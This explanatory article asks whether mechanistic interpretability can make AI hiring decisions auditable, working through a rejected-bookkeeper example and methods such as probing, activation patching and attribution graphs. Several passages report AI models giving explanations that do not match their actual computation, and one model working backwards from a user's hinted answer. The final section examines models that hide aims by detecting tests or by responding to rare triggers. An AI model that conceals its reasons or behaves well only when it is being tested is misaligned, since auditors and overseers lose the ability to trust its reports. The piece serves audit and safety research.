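# Can Mechanistic Interpretability Make AI Decisions Auditable Enough for Ethical Verification?

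## What does it mean to audit an AI decision for ethics?

Mechanistic interpretability uses causal analysis of a neural network's internal parts to study how the network computes its outputs. Many AI systems that make or shape decisions about people are black boxes, meaning an observer can see the inputs and outputs but either cannot access or does not understand the computation in between. Some researchers hope that mechanistic interpretability will let an auditor follow that computation closely enough to check a decision against an ethical standard.

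Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a bookkeeping job. Its software passes each one to a large language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text), along with the job description and the question of whether to interview the applicant. The software then ranks the applicants by the probability the model gives to "yes", and recruiters read the top 40 applications. One candidate, with twelve years of experience and an eighteen-month gap in her employment history, ranks 212th and gets a rejection by email.

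The rejected applicant wants to know what counted against her, and whether she would have been given an interview without the gap in her work history or with a different name. The employer wants to know whether the software's ranking identifies people who can do the job, and whether using it could lead to a discrimination claim. An outside auditor has to find answers that would satisfy someone who trusts neither the employer nor the software vendor.

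A California court is now hearing a dispute of this kind about Workday's recruiting software, which more than 11,500 organisations use. The plaintiff says the software blocked him from over 100 jobs before any employer considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026). In June 2026 the judge allowed a claim that the software can screen people out based on "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. Workday replied that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026).

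By November the argument had moved to more basic facts. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings in which Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 or more people who joined the age claim. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. The court has not ruled on these claims, and the hearing is set for March 2027. But the filings show why an auditor, before trying to explain a decision, needs a record that a particular model, in a particular configuration, processed a particular person's application.

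### What an audit has to establish

In an audit, someone examines a system or a decision against a stated standard and reports the findings to others. A certificate is a signed statement, based on an audit, that a given version of a system met a given requirement. It is for people who took no part in the audit. Ethical verification means checking that a decision or a system meets a stated ethical requirement, using evidence another party can examine.

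The word "stated" matters because nobody can check that a ranking is "fair" until someone says what would count as unfair. An auditor can check, for example, whether swapping a man's name for a woman's changes the interview rate by more than one percentage point. Others must also be able to examine the evidence, so a vendor's assurance that it has tested its own product is not yet verification, however careful the tests were. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) go further, arguing that audits, certification and insurance need causal evidence about what happens inside a model. They propose mechanistic interpretability as the way to get it.

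The evidence an auditor needs depends on what they have to confirm. The rejected bookkeeper wants to know why their application came 212th. Researchers call the answer to that kind of question a local explanation. It covers a single input and usually describes what would have had to be different for the result to change.

A regulator is more likely to ask how the system decides across many cases, such as whether an employment gap lowers the ranking of all applicants, mainly of women, or only of applicants in some occupations. Answering this requires a global explanation, which can't easily be derived from an explanation of a single decision, or vice versa. A model might mark the bookkeeper down for her gap but ignore similar gaps in most other applications. And if it marks applicants down by three percentage points on average for a gap, it still may not have marked her down at all.

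An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks some property. One example is Workday's statement that its technology does not look at race, age or disability. An auditor can refute such a claim with a single counterexample but cannot quite prove it with any number of clean results. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen applications and finds none in which race changed the outcome. By the usual statistical standard, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about one applicant in a pool of 400. That bound holds only for applications like the ones in the test.

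### How a transformer turns an application into a decision

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a fixed series of steps. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers.

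Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process in a way that most later work has adopted. Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from one position to another, so that the dates of the bookkeeper's last two jobs can affect what the network computes at the end of the text. The other part, called an MLP, works on each position separately. Nothing overwrites the stream directly; each part adds its result to what is already there. At the last position, after L layers, the stream is therefore a plain sum:

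x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the vector for the last token, and a and m are the contributions of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer. To produce an answer, the network compares x with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. For a yes-or-no question the comparison comes down to one number (leaving aside a rescaling step):

log(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no") = (u_yes − u_no) · x

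where u_yes and u_no are the stored vectors for the two answers. A higher number means a higher place in the ranking. In this narrow sense the decision about the bookkeeper is entirely open to view, since anyone with the network and her application can recompute it to the last decimal place.

That computation uses two kinds of numbers. Weights are set during training and are the same for every applicant. Activations are computed as the network processes each input, so the bookkeeper's differ from everyone else's. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but people can hardly read, and the activations to the program's memory while it runs.

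The comparison helps to explain why publishing a model's weights does not by itself explain how the model works. A weight specifies how strongly one activation affects another. Olah's example is the line of code y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Programmers name their variables, but training does not label a model's activations. Even the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically although every number in the stream has changed. An auditor can run and study a published model, but still has to work out what its activations represent.

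### Four sources of evidence

**Behavioural tests** examine only a model's outputs. The auditor submits the bookkeeper's application twice, with and without the gap, and compares the results. Repeating this with many applications gives an estimate of how much the gap matters. The method comes from studies of human employers, in which researchers sent out matched résumés under different names.

**The model's own written reasoning** is available when a model writes out its steps before answering, and it is easy to read and collect. But this reasoning is also model output, and it can leave out the factors that determined the decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models gave neutral-sounding justifications for interview decisions even when comparisons of matched résumés showed that the decisions depended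 on race or gender.

**Input-attribution methods** score how much each part of the input raised or lowered the output. LIME makes many altered copies of one application, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for similar applications. SHAP adds the parts of the input in different orders and averages the change each part makes to the output. Neither method needs access to the network's internals, but Sengupta and colleagues warn that a developer can manipulate SHAP so that it attributes a decision to harmless features when the decision depends on a sensitive one.

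**Mechanistic analysis** examines the network's internal activations. The analyst looks for those that represent, say, an employment gap, changes them, and checks whether the answer changes too. This method requires the most labour and access of the four.

Sengupta and colleagues call LIME and SHAP correlational and mechanistic methods causal. This slightly overstates the contrast, because LIME and SHAP do intervene, though only on the input. They can indicate that deleting the gap raises the score, but not what the network computed from the gap, such as whether it treated the gap as a sign of illness or as lost practice.

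*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the first two sources can diverge. The researchers had seven language models from 2025 screen 1,336 pairs of résumé and job description. A separate language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each résumé, one with more of the factor and one with less. The researchers then counted how often the decision flipped between the two versions. If a factor is irrelevant, flips should go in both directions about equally often, so a clear imbalance shows influence. Where they found an imbalance, they checked the written reasoning in the flipped cases and recorded an "unverbalized bias" if the model cited the factor as a justification in no more than 30 per cent of that reasoning.

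The tests found several such biases. GPT-4.1 accepted applicants with names suggesting they were Black about three percentage points more often than applicants with names suggesting they were not. In one version of the gender test, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by five points. On a parallel task with loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive obstacle in one version and an acceptable risk in the other because of one added sentence about religion. Written reasoning was still informative. Of the combinations of model and factor that did not qualify as unverbalized biases, 83 per cent were excluded because the reasoning cited the factor.

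Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is proper. One of the models favoured applicants with better Spanish, which might be improper for a warehouse job but sensible for a bilingual call centre. The test cannot determine whether such a preference is proper, and the researchers leave that judgement to a later audit.

### Where mechanistic interpretability came from

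The term "mechanistic interpretability" comes from Chris Olah, a researcher who began the work on image-recognition networks. Dario Amodei, a longtime colleague who now runs the AI company Anthropic, credits Olah as one of the first to try to understand the inner workings of neural networks systematically. The founding text is *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They wrote that most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed looking closely at the parts, as early microscopists did, and spending thousands of hours studying single neurons and the weights between them.

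"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features, meaning directions in a layer's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, are the basic units of a network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small sub-networks that carry out an identifiable step. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The paper traces how a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier, draws on detectors for wheels and windows. It also identifies neurons that respond to curves and tests this interpretation in seven ways. In the most demanding test, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their account of the algorithm, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. The paper also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.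 Such neurons have been a central difficulty for the field ever since.

Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models in December 2021. They started with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, and said that a full account of a large model was still a very long way off.

Mechanistic interpretability differs from earlier explainable AI in its ambition and in the range of inputs its explanations cover. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety (2024)*, a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. A language model can receive more possible texts than anyone could test. Saliency maps, an older technique that highlights the parts of an image that an output is most sensitive to, avoid this problem by explaining the network's behavior only around one example. Olah argues that the weights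 are a finite description of what the network does with *every* input, so someone who could read them would not need to check the inputs one by one.

The boundary is less clear than these contrasts suggest. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) recount how language-processing researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering methods that language-processing research had used for years, including the probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off a model's activations. They define mechanistic interpretability broadly enough to include both groups, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

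Looking inside a model does not replace testing it from outside. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the opposition between mechanistic and behavioural methods misleading at best. A researcher who switches off part of a network learns what that part did from how the output changes, and behavioural findings often suggest where to look. For the bookkeeper's auditor, a paired test that shows a penalty for employment gaps would be a sensible first step before examining the model's internals.

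## How is a decision traced through a model's internals?

Paired tests can show an auditor that the bookkeeper's employment gap or name changes her score. They don't show where in the network this happens or how the network represents the gap. Researchers have several tools for finding this out, but the tools support different claims. For instance, a tool that finds a concept in the activations gives no evidence that the concept affected the decision.

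*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to start. An analyst can name a concept in advance and search the network for it, usually with a probe. Or the analyst can take the network apart without first deciding what to look for, describe what each part seems to do, and test the description.

### Reading a concept with a probe

To build a probe for employment gaps, the auditor might collect 2,000 applications, half of them with a gap, and run each one through the model. At one layer and one token position she saves the residual stream. Each saved activation is a vector h, and the probe computes

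p = σ(w · h + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the application contains a gap. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a single number that shifts the threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for applications with a gap and close to 0 for the rest. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

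If the probe also sorts new applications correctly, the auditor can claim that the layer contains information about gaps in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. This alone is useful when the employer believes it has removed an attribute. If the employer deletes names before the model sees an application and a probe still recovers the applicant's sex, the rest of the text reveals it and the information has reached the activations.

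A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A language model's activations carry a great deal that has no bearing on the answer, such as whether a résumé uses British or American spelling. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations and need carefully chosen data. If most of the training applications with gaps came from women, w may point partly towards "woman", and the probe will respond to women who have never been out of work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends following every probe with a causal test.

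A negative result is also hard to interpret. The information may be missing from the network, stored at another layer, or encoded in a form that no weighted sum can recover. A probe can also detect only the information that researchers thought to look for.

### Splitting an activation into features

To find concepts that nobody listed, the auditor has to break an activation into parts. Most single neurons are poor candidates for these parts because they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In*, for example, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features to store than a layer has dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions.

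For example, suppose a layer with two neurons has to store three features: an employment gap, an accountancy qualification and a foreign address. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, but they can lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When an application has only the employment gap, the activation is (1, 0). It has a value of 1 along the gap direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, and the next layer can ignore the negative values.

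When an application has both the gap and the qualification, the activation is the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and each feature scores 0.5 where it should score 1. So the scheme works well as long as the features seldom occur together. But it makes the network harder to understand, because the first neuron takes part in all three features and can't be interpreted on its own. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, with room for a far larger number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

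A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set:

h ≈ ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Each dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature in this activation. The vector b is a constant, and n, the number of features, is usually many times the length of h. An encoder computes the strengths from h. In a common version, training minimises

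‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Without it the autoencoder could use every direction a little, and the sum would be as hard to read as the original activation.

The auditor can now list the features that are active on the bookkeeper's application, and might find one she would never have probed for, such as a feature that responds to texts about parental leave. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the training rewards features for making sense to people. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and naming what they have in common.

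One can test such a label by checking whether it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. But a label can pass this test even if it describes something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to. For example, a feature labelled "employment gap" may respond to childcare instead. Lan and colleagues add that a feature can fail to respond to some instances of its own concept. No feature accounts for the remainder, h − ĥ. At this stage, the auditor has an approximate list of active features but does not know which of them affected the score.

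### Testing cause by patching

To find out how a component affects the decision, the auditor has to change the component and see what happens. The crudest way is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better, since zero has no special meaning as an activation. Both versions remove everything the component was carrying. If an attention head carries both the applicant's name and the job title, ablating it will change the score without showing which of the two mattered.

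Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the value it has for a slightly different input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run, it processes a matching prompt about the Colosseum. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one component's activation replaced by the one saved from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component helps produce the answer.

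The patching score expresses the result as a fraction:

patching score = (S_patched − S_corrupted) ÷ (S_clean − S_corrupted)

S is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, "Paris" and "Rome". A patching score of 0 means restoring the component changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it brought back the whole effect.

Here is how this could look for the job-application model, with invented numbers. S is now the score for inviting the applicant minus the score for rejecting her, which is the same log ratio of "yes" to "no" that determines the ranking. With her original name, the bookkeeper gets 2.0. With a name that suggests a different ethnic background, and every other word unchanged, she gets 0.8. The auditor runs the version with the swapped name again, and restores the output of one attention head from the original run. The score rises to 1.7, so for this head the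 patching score is

(1.7 − 0.8) ÷ (2.0 − 0.8) = 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 75%

Restoring the head's output alone recovers three quarters of the lost score, so that output evidently differs between the two versions in a way that affects the score. Neither the probe nor the autoencoder could provide this causal finding about the employer's own model.

Restoring the head alone recovers 75 per cent, but another component might recover 60 per cent by itself, because later components receive the signal from earlier ones and pass it on. The percentages are therefore not shares of responsibility. Restoring a component in a late layer also restores the effects of every earlier layer that fed into it, so the head in the example may only be relaying a difference that arose elsewhere.

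The result also doesn't show that the model needs this head. To test that, the auditor has to run the experiment in reverse, putting the activation from the swapped-name run into the original run to see whether the score falls. The two experiments can give different results. If a high score requires two heads that both carry the original name, restoring only one doesn't raise the score, but corrupting either one lowers it. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the score back, but corrupting one doesn't lower it because the other compensates.

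Real networks have such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails, and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. An auditor who switched off the original head and saw only a small drop would underestimate how much that head normally contributes.

The 75 per cent also applies only to the effect of swapping the name, because patching finds components that handle the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of asking which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between these prompts finds the parts of the network that distinguish the two people, but misses any part that recognises political leaders in general. In the bookkeeper's case, it would miss the part that marks her down for her employment gap, since the gap is the same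 in both versions. A name can also suggest age and social class as well as ethnicity. To find out which of these the head responds to, the auditor would have to try many names that differ in one respect at a time.

Details of the method can also change the answer. Zhang and Nanda repeated a well-known experiment on how GPT-2 XL, an older language model, recalls facts. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's name, the effect peaked sharply in the middle layers. This peak was two to five times as high as the one they found when they swapped in another real name. They recommend swapping names because noise may push the network into states that ordinary text never produces.

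They also recommend measuring the difference between the two answers' scores, as in the example above, rather than the probability of one answer. The choice of measure changes the result even in the invented example. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the scores 2.0, 0.8 and 1.7 correspond to probabilities of 88, 69 and 85 per cent, and the head recovers 82 per cent of the effect when measured by probability. A second auditor cannot check a patching result unless the audit report also gives the prompts and the measure used.

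### Pushing the model with steering

Steering also intervenes on the activations, but it needs no second prompt. It adds a chosen direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction, α sets how far to move h along v, and h′ is the activation the model continues with. The direction can come from a probe's weights w or a feature's decoder direction dᵢ. It can also be the average activation on applications with a gap minus the average on applications without one. A negative α moves the activation away from the concept.

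If pushing towards "employment gap" lowers the score across many applications, and pushing away raises it, then the model's answer responds to that direction. But the direction may have played no part in the original decision. In the last layer, for example, the score is (u_yes − u_no) · x, ignoring the rescaling, so adding αv to x changes the score by α(u_yes − u_no) · v. Unless v is at right angles to u_yes − u_no, this changes the score whatever v represents, and a large enough α can make the change as large as one likes. In earlier layers, the effect is harder to predict because it has to pass through the rest of the network, but an auditor should have the same concern.

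It helps to check how strong an intervention had to be to change a model's answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, for the opposite of "small" and injected synonym features into the model. It gave a synonym instead only when they injected those features at about four times the strength they have in an ordinary request for a synonym.

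*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) puts such results on a scale by dividing the average effect of steering by the effect of a thorough patch, which replaces the last token's activation after every remaining layer with its value from the correct prompt. A ratio of 1 means that steering moved the answer as far as the patch did. An auditor who gets a ratio above 1 has learned that steering can push the model further than the real information does.

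### Mapping the steps with an attribution graph

To learn how an employment gap turns into a lower score, the auditor needs a circuit that includes the steps in between. Patching a single component does not reveal those steps. She could work out a circuit by hand with path patching, in which a change to one component reaches only one chosen later component. This can show, for instance, whether one head affects the output through a second head, or affects it directly while the second only strengthens the signal. A large model has far too many possible paths to try them all.

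Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, automated much of the work for Anthropic's models. They begin by building a replacement model, in which features with recognisable meanings take over from the MLPs. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate a step of the computation, producing an MLP's output from its input. At layer ℓ it computes

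f_ℓ = J(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

m̂_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) f₁ + D_(2→ℓ) f₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) f_ℓ

The residual stream at that layer is x_ℓ. The encoder E_ℓ is a table of weights that turns x_ℓ into feature strengths, and J sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The result, f_ℓ, is now a list of strengths. The decoders D use the features of this layer and every earlier one to compute the output m̂_ℓ, which should match m_ℓ, the real MLP's contribution. As with the autoencoder, training penalises inaccuracy and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

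The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt they study. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns, which record the positions each head drew on, from the original model's run and hold them fixed. With these corrections, the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

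Next they calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_(s→t) = f_s × w_(s→t)

where f_s is the strength of the source on this prompt and w_(s→t) is the total weight of the connections from s to t. Since the attention patterns are fixed, these contributions simply add up to the target's input. Features and contributions together form the attribution graph, with the words of the prompt at one end and the possible answers at the other. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning step typically removes about nine tenths of the features at the cost of a fifth of the explained behaviour, and researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

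Lindsey and colleagues used the method to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the graph estimates the sum, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" leading to a feature for a sum of about 92. Another path handles only the last digits. It includes a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

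The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, but no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

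The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by suppressing groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place while the rough size stayed intact. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same logic predicts 92. The experiments supported the graph's overall division into two paths, but not all of its detail.

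Šekrst and Geld regard experiments of this kind as the best standard available, with the reservation that the features belong to the substitute. They compare the substitute to a laboratory animal that biologists study to draw conclusions about another species. The researchers still observe the effect in the original model, so a wrong account can fail the test.

Another case from the same work is closer to what an auditor fears, because the model worked backwards from an answer it had been given. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the result of a calculation involving cos(23423), which it cannot compute on its own, and mentioned that the user had already got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that the intermediate value came from the user's answer. Since the next step was to multiply by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When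 the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. Similarly, a hiring model could settle on a rejection first and produce the reasons afterwards.

The graph could not show why the model attended to the user's hint. The method copies attention patterns from the original run without explaining them, so it traces what information an attention head moved but not why. This omission is serious for a decision about a job applicant, since much may depend on why the model attended to the gap. A later method, published on Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, the Transformer Circuits Thread, adds some of the missing attention computations.

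If a graph passes testing, the auditor can name some of the steps that led from this application to this score, but she can't rule out others. Lindsey and colleagues also found no satisfying explanation for most prompts.

### Turning activations into prose

All these methods take expert labour. Newer tools let an auditor read an activation as English text. One such tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to take an activation as input and answer questions about it, such as whether the text that produced it mentions an illness. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles trained on varied tasks could handle unfamiliar ones and matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests.

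Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. An oracle can also pick up a suggestion from the question and answer plausibly without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and found that small changes in wording moved the test results by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

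Their natural language autoencoder avoids the need for known answers. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The reconstructor sees only the description, and tries to produce the original activation from it. Its attempt is R(z), and the pair train together to minimise the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

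over a large collection of activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind from which the reconstructor did best.

The reconstructor's score is the fraction of variance it explains, which is 0 if it does no better than guessing the average activation every time and 1 if it recovers every activation exactly. The versions for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

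The formula does not require z to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start both models off with Claude-written summaries of ordinary text, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. This keeps the descriptions in fluent English.

A high reward does not make the verbalizer's descriptions true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the applicant has been in prison" for every application with an employment gap, and for no others. The reconstructor would soon learn to associate this sentence with the activation for a gap, and would recover the activation very well. The description would receive a high reward even though it was false for applicants who had simply taken time off. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. A text can contain enough information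 to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation represents.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that came close to this imaginary case. Researchers had Claude write false descriptions for the initial training, such as one saying that a notice about Latin American textiles traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. After full training, the autoencoder explained 68 per cent of the variance, even though 99.3 per cent of its claims were untrue of the text. An autoencoder that started from honest descriptions explained 70 per cent.

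The researchers suggest that a few accurate details account for most of the score. Even the false descriptions usually included the correct last word of the text, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 67 per cent.

Honest initial training does not solve the problem either. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models and followed them over time. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text, but they also contained a larger share of unsupported claims and badly written passages. By the end, around four in five claims had no support in the text or contradicted it.

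Lek and colleagues also show that the training can fail to reward true information. Every activation in their set-up has length 1, and with the best possible reconstructor the expected error for a description is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all the activations that fit it. If four equally likely activations point north, south, east and west, their average is zero, so the error without any description is 2. The true description "It points east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing it.

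These studies check descriptions against the text the model was reading. A description may say that the bookkeeper has been ill when her application doesn't mention illness. The verbalizer may have made this up, or the model may have inferred illness from the gap. In the second case, the description correctly reports what the model inferred, even though it is false about her. An auditor would most like to have claims of this kind, but reading the application can't show whether they are true.

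Descriptions can be useful even before anyone has settled this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a description containing false claims can still help a monitor choose the right account of an activation from several, if the claims that distinguish the accounts are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names and details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more reliable. They read the descriptions for themes and check what they find with other methods.

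One such check edits the text and uses the change to steer the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description written while Claude Opus 4.6 was composing a couplet, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", and changed the related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two activations as the steering direction v. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with a rhyme that matched the edit. In a second experiment, they edited a description to say that even numbers would be penalized instead of rewarded, and the model began to choose odd ones. They take this as evidence that the text had captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld accept the causal link but not the word "belief", because steering would have the same effect on a representation of the instructions or a mere tendency towards one answer.

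For an auditor, a sentence such as "the model treats the gap as a sign of illness" is a hypothesis to test. She could look for an illness feature, patch it between applications with and without the gap, and see whether the score changes. The table shows what each method can establish on its own.

| Method | Question answered | Strongest claim licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Is this concept present in the activations? | A weighted sum can recover the concept at this layer, on inputs like those tested |
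| Sparse autoencoder | Which features make up this activation? | The activation is roughly a sum of these features, each active on a certain kind of text |
| Patching or ablation | Does this component affect the output? | On these inputs, changing the component changes the score by this much |
| Steering | Does the output respond to this direction? | A push of this strength in this direction shifts the score |
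| Attribution graph, tested by intervention | What steps led to this output? | These steps contributed to this output, possibly among others |
| Natural language autoencoder or activation oracle | What might this activation represent? | A hypothesis for other methods to test |

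## What can an auditor learn from the internals that testing cannot show?

A behavioural test can show whether a name changes the bookkeeper's score, and it costs less than analysing the model's internals. The main reason to look inside a model is to support claims that something is absent, such as a hidden aim.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators now expect proof of such claims from tests that can't supply it. Put step by step, the argument for looking inside is:

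1. Regulators and buyers sometimes need to know that a model lacks a property, such as a hidden aim.
2. A model that has the property may not show it during tests. It then leaves the same test record as a model without it.
3. A record that both models would produce cannot tell an auditor which of them she has.
4. So test results cannot establish that the property is absent.
5. Two models that behave differently in use must differ somewhere inside, so internal evidence might tell them apart.

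In this sense, a model can hide a property without intending to. It hides an aim, for example, if the aim affects what it does in use but not in tests, whatever the reason.

The third step is a consequence of Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds of a hypothesis:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(record | hidden aim) ÷ P(record | no hidden aim)

Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the model has a hidden aim. If the model would be certain to pass every test with or without that aim, the odds stay at 1 to 99 however many tests it passes.

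The fifth step is true but implies less than it seems to. If a model behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested, its activations during the test should carry that information, and a probe might find it. But if the bad behaviour depends on a rare phrase that none of the tests contain, the activations during testing may look entirely normal, and the auditor would have to find the trigger in the weights. Seth and Sankarapu accept that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

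### How much a clean test record proves

A hidden aim that shows itself now and then is a more tractable problem. If a model fails each of n independent tests with probability p, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If an auditor runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. To lower the bound to one in a million, she would need three million tests without a failure.

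The formula also requires the tests to be a random sample of the cases that matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it does not identify as tests, and that it identifies 99 per cent of tests correctly. Then 0.1 per cent of tests produce a failure, and the model has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. If it identifies 99.9 per cent of tests, that chance rises to 74 per cent. In both cases it misbehaves 10 per cent of the time in real use, which is 100 times the bound the auditor calculated.

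### Amodei's forecast

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei put the same worry less formally. He compared looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might tell you something, but they would be unreliable. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that users could exploit.

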